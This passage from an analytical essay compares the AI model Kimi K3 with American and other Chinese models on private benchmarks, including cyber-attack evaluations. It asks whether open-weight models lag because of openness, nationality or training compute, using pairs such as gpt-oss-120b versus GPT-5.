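The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation included private benchmarks when it tested three DeepSeek models in 2025. American models did better on almost every test, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. K3 came out ten months after those results, and programming is one of its strengths, so at least one of the two weaknesses was not permanent.

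The gap in cyber skills has lasted longer. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated multi-step attack, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times in ten. If each of those models also had ten attempts, a gap this wide would occur by chance alone about 6% of the time for a model with six successes and 2% of the time for one with seven.

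The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability, so customers would not see the same gap. K3 still outperformed earlier open-weight models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a web browser's code engine into working attacks. It scored 32%, while the best earlier open-weight model scored 24%.

A lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks agrees much better with the ECI estimate than with the Artificial Analysis index. The latter seems to reward more than preparation, though, because one of K3's best results comes from a fully private test, so memorised questions can't explain it. The test, AA-Briefcase, asks for spreadsheets and other documents based on thousands of input files. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 second only to Fable 5 on it, and 727 rating points above K2.6. However, K3 took nearly an hour per task and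 cost more to run than Opus 4.8, so some of the result may come from compute used after training.

The private tests suggest that K3 really is close to the frontier at office work and behind in cyber skills. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) gives distillation as a possible reason for the gaps in cyber skills and mathematics. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude is clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it. Moonshot may also have decided that office work and programming were worth more to its customers than cyber skills and mathematics, which would produce the same pattern even without distillation.

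### Openness, country or compute?

At its release, K3 was four to five months behind on the ECI and 4.5 points below Fable 5. That gap is ordinary compared with Epoch AI's recent average for open-weight models, which is four months and 8 points. The lag might come from being open-weight, being Chinese, or having less compute, and most of the models concerned share all three traits.

These explanations would be hard to separate with a regression. If every open-weight model were Chinese and every closed one American, the terms for openness and country would be identical, and only their combined effect could be estimated. Separating the two effects therefore depends on exceptions, such as open-weight American models and closed Chinese ones, and few of these have compute estimates.

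OpenAI provides the most useful exception, because it released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, two days before GPT-5 in August 2025. The two models therefore share a country, a developer and nearly the same release date. GPT-5 used an estimated 13 times as much compute, which predicts a lead of 13.6 ECI points at a slope of 12 and 7.9 at a slope of 7. The actual lead was 10.4, so compute alone can account for it. Openness could have raised gpt-oss-120b's score by as much as 3 points or lowered it by as much as 2.5. This is only one pair of models, and the compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

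Alibaba's models are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Its closed Qwen3-Max and open-weight Qwen3-235B-Thinking both have an ECI of 145.3, although Qwen3-Max used about three times the compute. But Epoch AI scored a version of Qwen3-Max without reasoning, which may hide a real advantage for the closed model.

Open-weight models probably lag because of which companies release them, since there is no obvious reason why publishing a model's parameters would make it worse. The American companies with the most compute sell access to their best models and keep the parameters private, whereas Chinese companies with less compute often give theirs away to gain customers.

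Among open-weight models, Chinese ones seem to have the advantage. China's Qwen3-235B-Thinking beat the American gpt-oss-120b at equal compute. The American company Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, the day before Moonshot announced K3. HFS Research's *LLM rivals bunch up on performance* (2026) lists Inkling with 975 billion parameters and a score of 41 on the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 51 with 753 billion. But Thinking Machines is a new company, so inexperience is as good an explanation for the gap as nationality. Total parameters are also a poor substitute for training compute.

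Chinese open-weight models also differ widely in capability. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored 57, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44. The 13-point gap between K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is more than four times the gap between K3 and the top-scoring model. Size may explain some of the difference, since K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token and DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion. If both were trained on the same number of tokens, K3 would have used about twice as much training compute.

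Later releases make the effect of nationality harder to isolate, because developers elsewhere build on published Chinese designs. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model from August with 688 billion parameters, built for a government programme on national AI. Its developers chose the number of attention heads partly based on Moonshot's findings from Kimi K2. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open family of models from November that is unrelated to Moonshot's K2. It reports that three of the models take their basic dimensions from Alibaba's Qwen3, and that the two largest in the family take their expert layers from DeepSeek. K3 also uses DeepSeek's method of compressing attention. If these designs save compute, the saving now appears in the residuals for models from several countries.

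Some non-Chinese models have already overtaken K3 on individual tests. On one benchmark listed on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, Inkling 2 Small scored 14.1% and France's Mistral Large 4 scored 13.9%, while K3 scored 12.2% and Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 scored 9.4%. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, and a two-point difference on one test is weak evidence of a general change.

Compute is the best supported of the three explanations for the gap between open-weight and closed models, because it predicts the difference between OpenAI's two models reasonably well. It does not explain why Alibaba's model beat OpenAI's open-weight one at equal compute. An American company that released its largest model openly, or a Chinese one that trained with as much compute as OpenAI, would provide a much better test than any pair now available.
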